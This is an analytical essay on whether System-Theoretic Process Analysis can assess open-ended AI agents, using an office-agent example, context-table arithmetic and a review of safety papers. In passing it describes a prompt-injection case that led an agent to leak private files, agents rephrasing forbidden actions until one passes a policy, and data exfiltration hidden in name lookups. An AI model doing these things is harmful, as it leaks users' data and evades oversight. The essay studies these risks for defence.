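# Whether System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis (STPA) Scales to Open-Ended AI Agents

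## What the method does, and what makes an agent open-ended

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out in advance how a system could do harm and what must stay true to prevent it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it, and engineers have used it mostly on aircraft, cars, railways and defence systems. The reference text is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), which later work on AI cites for its definitions.

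Proposals to use STPA on AI go back a few years. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that changes to the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, so the analysis must include the users, operators and institutions around it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from other industries and chose STPA, although the standard they started from does not list it, because they wanted a technique that could handle complex interactions. They also warn that STPA is itself very complex. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that Khlaaf also proposed it in 2023, for behaviour that emerges when subsystems interact. Its use is more recent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (June 2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, still described STPA as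 having only "recently started to be applied to frontier AI systems".

It is unclear whether STPA scales to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software tools. STPA was developed for machines with a known purpose and a limited set of commands, and an agent with a web browser and a command line has neither.

### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of how accidents happen. Older techniques, such as fault tree analysis, treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, and the weakened tank bursts. Under this model, engineers prevent accidents by making the parts more reliable or by putting barriers between the links in the chain. Leveson explains in the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) that this was a reasonable simplification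 for the electromechanical systems of the 1960s, when engineers could study parts separately and testing caught most design errors. The chain model works much less well for accidents in which every part did what its specification required.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a standard example of an accident in which no component broke. The lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. According to Leveson and Thomas, the legs produced false signals as they unfolded. Engineers knew that legs of this kind do that, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

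STAMP describes such a case as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a control algorithm and a process model, which is whatever the controller takes to be true of the process. The literature usually calls the contents of this model "beliefs", whether they are values stored in a computer or a pilot's opinions. The lander's process model held that the spacecraft was on the ground, and stopping the engines would have been correct if it were. STAMP treats an accident as a failure of the whole system of controllers to enforce a safety constraint, in this case that the engines must not stop while the lander is in the air. Such a failure can happen without anything breaking. This is a large part of STAMP's appeal for AI, where the worrying cases mostly involve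 software that does the wrong thing while running without any fault.

### The four steps, worked once

An office agent, for example, takes requests in plain English from an employee and carries them out with twelve tools: search mail, send email, list calendar events, change calendar events, search files, read a file, write a file, share a file, look up a contact, post a chat message, browse the web, and run a shell command (any command the computer's operating system accepts). The employee types, "Move Thursday's budget meeting to Monday and send everybody the latest figures."

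STPA starts from losses, which are outcomes the stakeholders will not accept. Three will do here: loss of confidential information (L-1), loss of business through missed meetings or broken agreements (L-2), and loss of records (L-3). From these the analyst derives hazards. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. For the office agent:

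- H-1: Confidential information is within reach of people who have no permission to see it [L-1].
- H-2: People who rely on the office's messages hold wrong or outdated information [L-2].
- H-3: Records have changed or vanished and nobody can restore them [L-3].

A payroll file in a stranger's inbox is a hazard even if the stranger never opens it and no loss occurs. The analysis targets the hazard because the company can control where its files go but not what strangers read. Leveson and Thomas make the same point with a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind.

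In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram that places each controller above what it controls, with commands as downward arrows and feedback as upward arrows. The employee is above the agent, as is the administrator who grants it permissions. The mail system, calendar, file store and other tools are below it. The agent gets the results of its tool calls as feedback, and the employee gets a message from the agent reporting what it did. Drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a weakness. Unless the employee opens the sent-mail folder, their only feedback about the agent is text that the agent wrote.

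In the third step, the analyst takes each control action (a command on the diagram) and looks for contexts in which it leads to a hazard. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways.

| Way of being unsafe | Aircraft braking controller, from Leveson and Thomas | Office agent, "send email" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No brake command during the landing roll, although the automatic brake is armed | No notice to the attendees after the agent has moved their meeting [H-2] |
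| Given | Brake command during a normal take-off | An email contains information that a recipient has no permission to see [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Brake command comes too long after touchdown | The figures go out before the finance department has approved them [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Does not apply to a single email |

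The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. For example, an agent might switch on a forwarding rule for somebody's holiday and leave it running afterwards.

Each entry is an unsafe control action, which Leveson and Thomas divide into five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazards. The second row reads: the office agent (controller) provides (type) "send email" (control action) when the text or an attachment contains information that a recipient has no permission to see (context) [H-1]. The context has to describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believed them to be. In the next step, the analyst examines why the agent got it wrong.

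Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This claim seems right, but it covers only the forms an unsafe command can take, and the analyst still has to think of the contexts. They also tell analysts to check whether any parameter of a command could be insufficient, excessive or in the wrong direction. The check is clear for brakes, since braking has an amount and a left and a right. The parameters of "send email" are recipients, a subject, a text and attachments. An analyst can stretch the check to fit these (too much detail, the wrong addressee), but they have no scale of values to check.

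The fourth step explains how the hazard comes about, in what STPA calls a loss scenario. Suppose the budget spreadsheet has department totals on its first sheet and individual salaries on its second, and the file-reading tool returns only the first. In the agent's process model, the file then contains only department totals. If "everybody" on the invitation includes an outside contractor and the agent attaches the file, H-1 occurs. The braking controller has a similar scenario. Wheel-speed signals can drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system works, and the controller then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake.

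A wrong process model is one of four general reasons that Leveson and Thomas give for an unsafe command. The others are a breakdown of the controller itself, an inadequate control algorithm, and an unsafe command from another controller. Each can lead to further scenarios for the same email. The employee may have asked for that file without knowing about the second sheet, or the tool may have returned both sheets and the model still ranked "send everybody" above the confidentiality of the salaries. Some scenarios involve no unsafe control action. For example, the agent sends the salaries to the one colleague who is allowed to see them, and a forwarding rule in that colleague's mailbox sends a copy outside the company.

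The analyst inverts these statements to get safety constraints. The unsafe control action above becomes "The office agent must not send an email when the text or an attachment contains information that a recipient has no permission to see." The scenarios give narrower requirements, such as that the file-reading tool must report every sheet.

A computer could not check the main constraint as it stands. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) develops a checkable rule for a similar but smaller agent, a calendar assistant with three tools. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, the booking clashes with a work meeting, and the assistant reschedules the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. The paper adapts the steps of STPA to derive a requirement that such emails contain only essential details,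 and then a rule about data. The rule treats event details as private from everyone who is not attending, and forbids any "send email" call from passing on data that is private in this sense. The paper proposes that a separate program intercept each tool call and enforce the rule, so that safety does not depend on the model following it.

### Where the office agent departs from a braking controller

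*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes STPA as usually applied to systems such as aircraft, infusion pumps or braking controllers. An open-ended agent is an AI system that acts through tools and whose tasks, actions and surroundings nobody can list in advance. The office agent is open-ended for four reasons, which cause problems in different parts of the analysis.

The office agent's instructions are free text, so its responsibilities depend on what the employee types. The braking controller's responsibilities are set out in its design documents: brake on landing, pulse the brakes in a skid, and brake when the crew ask for it. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) distinguishes responsibilities that are fixed in the design, dynamic ones that reach the controller in real time, and adaptive ones that the controller develops and changes as it operates. A typed request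 is dynamic, and the sub-tasks into which the agent breaks it are adaptive. Classifying these responsibilities does not by itself provide a way to analyse ones that have not yet arrived.

An analyst can tell from the name what a "send email" tool does, but "run a shell command" could delete a directory, upload a file or, on many machines, send an email. The agent can also open a webmail page in the browser, so the constraint that took four steps to derive covers only one of at least three ways to send an email. An analyst can respond by constraining the movement of data instead of individual tools, which is roughly the approach of Doshi and colleagues. But they limit themselves to agents with a single task, because they think precise safety requirements are hard to state for general-purpose agents.

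The office agent's surroundings are open-ended too. It reads web pages and mail from strangers, and the text may include instructions, whereas a wheel-speed sensor can only supply readings, true or false. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. On a control diagram, that text would be feedback, but it worked as a command. STPA can accommodate attackers, since Leveson and Thomas have analysts check whether an adversary could inject or falsify each piece of feedback. But the case blurs the distinction between feedback and commands, on which the diagram depends.

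Finally, nobody wrote down the office agent's decision logic. Engineers specified the braking controller's algorithm and can read it. Training produced the agent's logic, so an analyst who reaches Thomas's prompt for the fourth step, "Why would <controller> make this decision?", has no specification to look up. This difference is easy to overrate, because nobody wrote down a pilot's decision logic either, and Leveson and Thomas analyse flight crews with the same procedure, using training, operating procedures and past experience. But a flight crew has a fixed set of cockpit controls and a manual that covers most situations. Dobbe, who favours the method, concedes that the flexibility of AI systems makes it hard to formulate process models and control structures for them. He adds that trying to do so could help people see when an AI system is a bad idea in the first place.

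All four are matters of degree. Without its shell, browser and free-text box, the office agent would be close to the three-tool calendar assistant, and nobody seriously doubts that STPA can handle a system that size.

### Four questions for the evidence

The question of whether STPA scales to agents combines several disputes. A person can consistently be optimistic about one and pessimistic about another, so it helps to take them separately.

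1. Can anyone enumerate the cases? The third step needs the contexts in which each command is unsafe. For a brake command these are a few phases of flight and a few faults. For "send email" they depend on who the recipients are, what the text and attachments contain, who approved what and what the employee meant, and the combinations multiply.

2. Can the model contain what matters? The analyst draws the control structure before the agent has done anything, and a hazard that runs through a connection missing from the diagram is easy to miss. Judgement enters here as well: Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts with the same sources to draw different structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make such judgements open to inspection without removing them.

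3. Can the analysis keep up with change? An administrator can give the office agent a thirteenth tool in an afternoon. Its supplier can replace the underlying model, after which the diagram looks exactly as before and the controller in the middle of it behaves differently. Leveson and Thomas hold that engineers who use STPA can easily keep complete links from the requirements to everything they produce for the system, and that these links make it easier to maintain and develop further. Whether that holds at this pace is a question about labour and cost.

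4. Does STPA find anything that threat modelling and red-teaming do not? Threat modelling means listing who or what might attack a system, by which routes and to what end. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more. They are the method's own developers, and the rivals they name are fault trees, event trees and other techniques that look for failures or for deviations from the intended design. A win over those techniques leaves open how STPA would do against a good red team.

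## How the number of cases grows with the agent's options

Early users of STPA had little beyond the four types of unsafe control action to guide their search for unsafe contexts. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, Thomas called this practice ad hoc and proposed a procedure to replace it. The analyst splits a context into variables, such as a train's motion, and their possible values, such as moving or stopped. Each control action gets its own context table, with a column for each variable and a row for each combination of values (Petzold and von Hanxleden, *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models*, 2024). For each row, the analyst decides whether the control action would be hazardous in that context.

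Thomas's main example is a controller for train doors. His table for giving the command "open doors" has five rows. In the table, "emergency" means any condition that requires passengers to leave the train.

| Train | Emergency | Position | Is opening the doors hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Only if the command comes too late |
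| Stopped | No | Away from a platform | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | No |

The second row shows why the labour can be worthwhile. If there is a fire on a moving train, passengers could fall out of open doors or be trapped with the fire by closed ones. No door controller can solve that, so Thomas considers other parts of the design, such as a passage to the next carriage and automatic brakes. The procedure also uncovered hazards from commands that go on too long, which early versions of STPA had no category for, so STPA's developers added one in 2011.

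### The full count

The number of cells in a full set of tables is

*N* = *A* × 4 × *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ

where *A* is the number of control actions, 4 is the number of types, and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the numbers of values that the *n* variables can take.

The office agent has twelve tools, so *A* is 12. An analyst could reasonably list six conditions that affect whether a tool call is safe: whether the information is confidential, whether every recipient may see it, whether the right person has given approval, whether a backup exists, whether the instruction came from the employee, and whether the action belongs to the assigned task. Each can be yes, no or unknown. The analyst includes "unknown" because the controller also needs a rule for when it lacks the information. Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* also includes this value for train doors,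 where four variables with three values and one with four already give 324 contexts per command.

Six variables with three values each give 729 contexts. With 12 tools and STPA's four types of unsafe control action, the analysis has 12 × 4 × 729 = 34,992 cells. At one minute per cell, that is 583 hours, or about fifteen working weeks. A team could do that, but the total grows quickly, mostly because of the variables. A thirteenth tool adds 2,916 cells, while a seventh variable triples the total to 104,976. With twelve variables, the total exceeds 25 million.

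The table also covers only one command at a time, whereas an agent makes long runs of tool calls, and calls that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, if the employee is allowed to see the payroll file, the agent may read it, and it may also open web pages. If it copies the salaries into a web address and opens that address, it leaks the salaries. With twelve tools there are 12¹⁰ possible runs of ten calls, about 62 billion, and an analyst checking one per second would need nearly 2,000 years. This figure is much too low, because it includes "run a shell command" as a single option. If each tool had only ten arguments worth distinguishing, there would be about 6 × 10²⁰ runs.

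### What the later steps add

Every unsafe control action that the analyst finds then needs loss scenarios. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, sorts these into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble lies. For the email that sends salaries to a contractor, they are:

- Class 1, the controller: the agent's input correctly showed that the file contained salaries the contractor may not see, and the agent sent it anyway.
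- Class 2, the feedback: the file-reading tool returned only the first sheet, so the input did not show the salaries.
- Class 3, the control path: the agent does not send the email, but the mail system receives a command to send it, perhaps an old one that was waiting in a queue.
- Class 4, the controlled process: the mail system receives no such command, but the file goes out anyway because of a forwarding rule.

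Writing a scenario in each of the four classes for every unsafe control action multiplies the work by four. One unsafe control action of each type for each of the twelve tools would produce 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 scenarios. If one in twenty of the 34,992 cells were unsafe, there would be about 1,750 unsafe control actions and 7,000 scenarios. Thomas shows examples from a real project in which specialists named the causes of a scenario in under fifteen minutes. At fifteen minutes each, 7,000 scenarios would take 1,750 hours.

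These are only the high-level scenarios. To refine one in Class 1, Thomas has the analyst examine the controller's responsibilities, decision-making, process model, interpretation of inputs, current mode and any other inputs it receives. If one of those inputs is an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst records it as a new unsafe control action in the third step and analyses it in the same way, so the list can grow during the analysis. Thomas ends Class 1 refinement at the boundary of the controller and assigns the reasons for a bad input to Class 2. This prevents the analyst from tracing the same cause twice, but there may still be a great many causes.

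The count is much larger when several controllers act together. Suppose the office agent hands part of its work to a second agent with the same tools. Each might expect the other to tell the attendees about the new time, or they might move the meeting to different hours. A table of one agent's commands would show neither problem. A table of pairs would have (12 × 4)² × 729 = 1,679,616 cells, and a third agent would bring it to about 81 million. Combinations also matter for a single agent if it can make several tool calls at once, since twelve tools allow 4,095 sets of simultaneous calls. Petzold and von Hanxleden, who generate models of a controller's behaviour from context tables, avoid these combinations by assuming "for simplicity" that the controller sends one command at a time.

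*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends STPA to unsafe combinations of this kind. The analyst looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority between controllers, and an abstraction-based algorithm keeps the number of combinations manageable. Kopeikin applied the method to crewed aircraft operating with uncrewed ones and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is one case study, but it suggests that the combinations matter in practice and that an analyst can search them without listing them all.

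### Working down from the hazards

A large number of contexts does not by itself defeat STPA. The method worked on train doors, where the controller faces infinitely many contexts because a train's speed is continuous. Thomas argues in the thesis that the analyst needs only two values for speed, stopped and moving, because nothing else about it affects whether opening the doors is hazardous. Defenders of STPA can similarly argue that most of the 34,992 cells need no separate analysis because the differences between them don't affect whether an action is hazardous.

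Their first argument concerns which variables belong in the table. STPA derives them from the hazards. Thomas illustrates this with a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam. The hazard is that the beam hits a prohibited part of the patient, which gives two variables: the area the machine is about to irradiate and the areas it must not. Details such as the position of the patient's table and the energy of the beam come in later, as factors that determine the first variable. Thomas contrasts this with the software versions of HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design. An analyst who starts from the software's data flows has to examine the harmless ones as well as the hazardous ones, and a complex system can have too many to examine.

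Suppose two variables are enough for the office agent: whether every recipient may see the information, and whether the action belongs to the assigned task. The count drops to 12 × 4 × 9 = 432. If each of the three hazards needed a different pair of variables, the analyst could draw up three sets of tables with 432 cells each, or 1,296 in all. Combining the variables in one table instead would multiply the number of cells with each added variable.

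Separate tables do have a cost, since two hazards can conflict. Suppose the agent has moved the meeting and the only notice it has drafted mentions a confidential matter. Sending the notice puts confidential information within reach of the wrong people, and withholding it leaves the attendees with the wrong time. Thomas states a formal check for such cases:

HP(*H*₁, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*) ⇒ ¬HNP(*H*₂, *SC*, *CA*, *Co*)

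HP means that hazard *H*₁ results if controller *SC* provides control action *CA* in context *Co*, and HNP means that hazard *H*₂ results if it does not. The rule must hold for every pair of hazards and every context. Where it fails, the controller causes a hazard whether or not it provides the action, so the engineers have to change something. Software can check the results for these conflicts, so the analyst does not have to build the large table to find them.

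Grouping the control actions reduces the count again. Thomas treats "execute passing maneuver" as one control action for a pilot, even though it includes entering data into the autopilot and talking to the copilot. The office agent's tools fall into five groups: reading (five tools), sending information to people (email, chat and file sharing), changing records (calendar and files), browsing the web, and running shell commands. That leaves 5 × 4 × 9 = 180 cells. Even if every cell were unsafe, there would be 720 high-level scenarios, which would take 180 hours at fifteen minutes each.

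Rows can also merge. For withholding the "open doors" command, Thomas has four variables with two values each, which gives sixteen contexts. Eight of them collapse into one row because the other variables don't matter when the train is moving. The printed table has six rows, although his text says five. His table for the valve that shuts off steam from a nuclear plant's steam generator also has sixteen contexts. Apart from timing, they reduce to the rule that the valve should close only if there is a leak or rupture and the other cooling systems can take over. Thomas reports that analysts have filled tables of hundreds of rows with a few such rules. Software can then find rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) uses language models to help complete an analysis.

 

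In the fourth step, Thomas has engineers look for solutions before they refine any scenario, because a problem solved at a high level needs no analysis at a lower one. For example, if the office agent's shell has no network connection, engineers can drop every scenario in which a shell command sends a file to a stranger over the network, however many such commands there are. Thomas, who developed this top-down approach, reports that it worked better on extremely complex systems than earlier attempts at STPA, but says it is unclear whether it takes longer. He gives no measurements for either observation.

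### Where the variety goes

Cutting the table from 34,992 cells to 180 moves distinctions out of the table and into phrases such as "may see the information" and "the assigned task". The agent's world is still as complex as before. Somebody has to define what these phrases cover, and a person or a program has to check whether they hold while the agent is running.

"Emergency" is such a phrase for the train. Thomas notes that separate columns for fire, smoke and toxic gas would make the table grow quickly, so he uses one column and says that later analysis "can and should" identify the types. He does some of this himself by linking "emergency" to fire, smoke and gas sensors. With such definitions, software can expand the short table into one with ten columns of lower-level readings, which would have 1,024 rows at two values per column. Thomas says asking engineers to read that table would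 be unreasonable, but the software can simplify it again into one they can review.

Grouping emergencies is harmless here because sensors can detect an emergency and the doors must do the same thing in every one. The sensors detect only the emergencies that engineers anticipated, so they might miss a flood on the line. But the engineers can see exactly what their definition of an emergency covers and can add to it.

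"Outside the assigned task" is much harder to define. Sensible colleagues could disagree about whether the employee's request about the budget meeting includes cancelling another meeting that has the room on Monday, looking through the attendees' private calendars for a free hour, or correcting figures that look out of date. Engineers can decide what counts as an emergency before the train enters service, but the office agent gets a new task with every request.

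No sensor can determine whether an action falls within the assigned task. The agent could ask the employee each time, but that would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent. A separate program could make the judgement, but it would need its own hazard analysis. If the agent judges for itself, the constraint "the agent must not act outside the assigned task" depends on the same judgement it was supposed to control.

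The difficulty becomes clear when an analyst tries to turn the constraint into something a computer can verify. Petzold and von Hanxleden translate rows of a context table into formulas of temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. For a command that is unsafe when given, the formula is G(*cv* → ¬*ca*), which means that whenever the context *cv* holds, the controller does not send the command *ca*. Software can check a model of the controller against this formula. For the train, *cv* might be "speed is not zero". If the analyst instead defines *cv* as "the action is outside the assigned task", the software cannot determine whether *cv* is true, even though the formula looks equally precise.

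Grouping actions can also hide a hazard that only some of them have. Email, chat and file sharing all send information to people, and all three are unsafe if a recipient isn't allowed to see the information. But a shared link, unlike a sent email, stays open after the agent has acted. An analyst who has email in mind will write "does not apply" under "stopped too soon or applied too long" and miss the case of a contractor who can still open the budget folder a year after leaving.

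The shell is a worse case because its commands differ so much that an analyst cannot judge them as a group in any context. Software cannot reliably sort the commands by their effects either, because no general procedure can determine from a program's text everything it will do. Restricting the shell works better than classifying its commands, because cutting the network connection blocks a whole class of effects without anyone having to recognise the commands that cause them.

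Leaving out a variable can do the same damage. With the two variables above, sending information is safe when everybody may see it and the action belongs to the task. Suppose the "latest figures" are a draft that the finance department has not approved. Every recipient may see them and the employee asked for them, so the analyst marks the cell safe, but the attendees end up with wrong figures. Adding approval as a third variable brings the count to only 5 × 4 × 27 = 540, but the analyst cannot tell from the smaller table that it is missing. Thomas concedes that his procedure "still relies on the user's ability to identify the relevant context variables and values". He adds, fairly, that no method can avoid this task. A filled-in table is therefore complete only with respect to the variables somebody chose.

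Even a correct high-level table can miss a hazard. The reactor software in Thomas's example cannot detect a ruptured tube directly and must infer one from the water level and radioactivity. He warns that this inference can be flawed, and that it may take a low-level analysis to find such flaws. The office agent likewise has to infer who may see a file. If the contractor has a company email address, the agent could mistake them for an employee and send them the salaries, even though the rule in the table was right.

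An open-ended agent has too many cases to list, so its assurance cannot depend on having listed them all. A top-down analysis may not need such a list. For example, the constraint "the shell has no network connection" covers every possible shell command without listing them. To argue from the number of cases that STPA does not scale, a critic would also have to show that an agent's hazards cannot be reduced to a manageable set of conditions that people can define and check. This would be hard to show for file permissions, because the file store already records who may open each file. The critic has a good case for "outside the assigned task", but it would apply equally to an agent with three tools if its users could ask it for anything.

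## Whether a model drawn in advance can cover an open-ended agent

Even if an analyst fills in every table for the office agent without mistakes, the agent could still cause a loss along a route missing from the control diagram, because the later steps of STPA start from what is on the diagram. This objection would apply to an agent of any size, even one with two tools and a ten-row table, if one of those tools let the agent make a third.

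### Routes that the agent builds as it works

An employee asks the office agent to send the team the sales figures every Monday. The agent could call "send email" each week, but it could also use the shell to write a short script and schedule the computer to run it. The script is a new controller that is missing from the analyst's diagram, which shows an employee, an administrator, an agent and twelve tools. Its process model is the list of addresses as of the day the agent wrote the script, and it receives no feedback. If somebody on the list leaves for a competitor, the script keeps sending them the figures [H-1], long after the agent has finished the task.

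The agent may also keep notes in a shared folder so that it can resume a task the next day. Anyone who can edit the folder can then give the agent instructions, which makes them a controller too.

Mylius points out that a process model can be inadequate because the situation has changed and nobody has updated the model. The analyst's diagram can go out of date in the same way, and here that happens without anyone at the company deciding to change anything.

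Defenders of STPA can reply that people do this too. Office staff set up private chat groups and unofficial spreadsheets, and safety engineers still analyse organisations. An analyst who thinks of the script can add "programs the agent has written" to the diagram, but thinking of it is the hard part. Fillingham, who has co-written research on loss of control over AI systems, describes an agent whose model, tools, permissions and human oversight all work as designed. The result is still unsafe, because these parts interact under conditions the designers did not fully anticipate. Fillingham reasonably uses this example to argue for STAMP, but it also means the analyst has to anticipate what the designers did not, and STPA's questions are most useful for things already on the diagram.

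### Instructions that change what counts as harm

Hazard H-3 for the office agent is that records have changed or vanished and nobody can restore them. Suppose a rejected job applicant asks the company to erase their file, as European data protection law often entitles them to do, and the employee passes the request to the agent. The agent should then delete the file permanently, and leaving a copy that somebody could restore would be the harm. The analyst can fix H-3 by limiting it to records that the company should keep, but whether a particular deletion is hazardous then depends on a legal question that arises with the request.

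A request can also lead to a loss that nobody listed. If an employee asks which cleaning products the caretaker can safely mix, a wrong answer could injure somebody, and the three listed losses do not include injury. Adding injury to the list would be quick, but tracing all the ways an office agent's answers could injure people would take much longer, because the questions can be about anything.

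In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, Snover reports from a STAMP workshop at MIT that the first step is to define the system, its goals and its losses, and that a loss is anything that would anger a stakeholder. But the caretaker became a stakeholder in the office agent only when the employee typed the question.

### A controller whose reasoning nobody designed

An analyst who asks why the braking controller would withhold a command can read its algorithm and check each branch, so the list of possible answers is finite. For the office agent, the analyst can only suggest answers and has no way to know when the list is complete. The request may have been ambiguous, a web page may have contained instructions, or training may have rewarded finishing tasks more than doing them carefully.

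*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains why better engineering of the model does not solve this. Formal methods assume that engineers can determine what a system does from how they design and build it, but the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns.

There is some evidence that STPA can cope with this. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and a generative model, to see whether opaque models, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs required major changes to the method. It found that STPA's main concepts and steps "readily apply", with a few adaptations. But Mylius describes the systems in these case studies as narrow, so they are weak evidence about an agent that accepts any request. *STAMP/STPA Informed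 Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) offers safety practitioners a framework for identifying AI-specific causes of lost control. Such a framework can suggest why an agent would act unsafely, much as studies of fatigue and distraction do for pilots.

This is probably the least damaging version of the objection. Even an analyst who doesn't know why the agent might email the salaries to a contractor can see that it must not. The explanation matters more when somebody tries to fix the agent itself, because without it nobody can be sure that retraining has removed the cause.

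### The missing operating envelope

Makers of automated cars cannot list everything a car will meet on the road either, so they limit where it may drive. An operating envelope, which the car industry calls an operational design domain, is the set of conditions and tasks for which someone has shown a system to be safe. In Khlaaf's example, a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. The analyst of the train doors also relied on an envelope. The train stands at platforms or moves between them, and the columns of the context table follow from that.

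Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack such an envelope, and that the number of possible applications has therefore made evaluating their risks "intractable". The paper, from March 2023, concerns models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. The argument is stronger for an agent that also acts through tools.

Khlaaf compares general models with aircraft. Regulators certify a particular design against particular airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model. Each would describe the application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the groups protected by discrimination law, and the assets at stake. On this view, analysts should start with one use of a general office agent, such as scheduling meetings for the finance team, rather than ask whether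 STPA can analyse the agent as a whole.

A company can write such a limit down, but keeping the agent within it is harder than keeping a car on the highway, because a car can compare its position with a map. An employee can take the agent outside the envelope mid-sentence by asking it to "move the meeting, and check whether the contractor's visa allows them to work here." Khlaaf's sample list of application areas has seventeen entries, including law, health and finance, and ordinary office requests could touch most of them. Somebody or something has to notice that the visa question is outside the envelope, which takes the same judgement as deciding what belongs to the assigned task.

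The company could instead define the envelope by what the agent can access, such as certain folders, accounts and network addresses. A program can check those limits without interpreting the request, but they do not stop the agent from working on immigration law.

### From the agent to the system around it

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can assure an open-ended agent by examining its state space, meaning all the situations it can be in and the actions it can take in each. An engineer can check every pair of state and action for a deterministic agent, but an agent built on a generative model may act differently in the same situation. It also sees only part of its surroundings and changes them in ways it cannot fully predict, so there is no complete plan to check in advance.

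Other problems come from the language model itself. A small change in wording can greatly change its behaviour. Because an agent reads its own output, it may reject a forbidden action and then rephrase it until one version gets past the policy. It may also carry out several harmless steps that together amount to a cyber-attack.

The claim about deterministic agents overstates how fully ordinary software can be checked, since a large program also has far more states than anybody can check. Instability is the more serious problem, because testers usually assume that a system that behaves well in one case will behave well in very similar ones, and that assumption is much less reliable here. The third step of STPA does not rely on it. Sending salaries to the contractor is unsafe regardless of which wordings would lead the agent to do it. This gives STPA an advantage over testing, at least for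 hazards the analyst has identified.

Bellay and colleagues conclude that safety work should concentrate on the system around the agent. They draw on how industries manage human error. The "person approach" blames the individual and responds with training or discipline, which for an agent would mean retraining. The "system approach" accepts that errors will happen and changes the surroundings to make them rarer or less damaging. For agents, they suggest restricted languages for inputs and outputs so that a program can check them, tool interfaces that reject unreasonable values, and "critic" agents that look for dangerous plans.

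This is a short ideas paper without experiments. It lists STPA as a keyword but does not include an STPA analysis. The comparison with people also has limits, since the paper describes the internal workings of agents as often less stable and reliable than those of humans. A critic agent may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that existing risk management techniques may not be enough when machine learning is a safety component.

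The general conclusion nevertheless agrees with STAMP. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, says that new causes of loss come especially from software and autonomy, and tells engineers to focus on enforcing constraints on behaviour instead of making components more reliable. Snover draws a similar lesson for AI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), where he is a fellow, summarises his view as an objection to treating AI as a system when it is one component of a system. None of this shows that engineers can write the necessary constraints for an agent that accepts any request.

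### Constraints at the boundary

The best way to handle an incomplete diagram is to place constraints where the agent's effects leave the system. If the company's mail server blocks confidential files addressed to outsiders, it blocks them whether they come from the agent, the Monday script or anything else the agent builds. The analyst then needs a complete list of exits instead of routes. There are fewer exits, and the administrator controls most of them, but they are still easy to overlook. For example, a computer that cannot open web pages may still be able to look up internet names, and a program can send data out by hiding it in the names it looks up.

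Negri (2026), of Amazon Robotics, pursues a related idea in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Negri notes that classical safety standards assume engineers specify all behaviour at design time, and proposes using STPA to design a supervisor that operates while the robot runs. The framework is still in development.

Doshi and colleagues apply the idea to software, using the three-tool calendar assistant. They begin with the people the assistant affects, the user and the other attendees, and ask what each of them values. They then define losses as violations of those values, such as a leak of the user's private information or late notice to attendees who want timely news. Next they ask which behaviour could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. Besides limiting what emails may contain, they require the assistant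 to promptly tell all other attendees about any change.

This is a reduced form of STPA. The paper describes no control diagram and does not go through the four types of unsafe control action. It therefore avoids the objection that the diagram is incomplete, but it gives little evidence about the parts of STPA the objection concerns.

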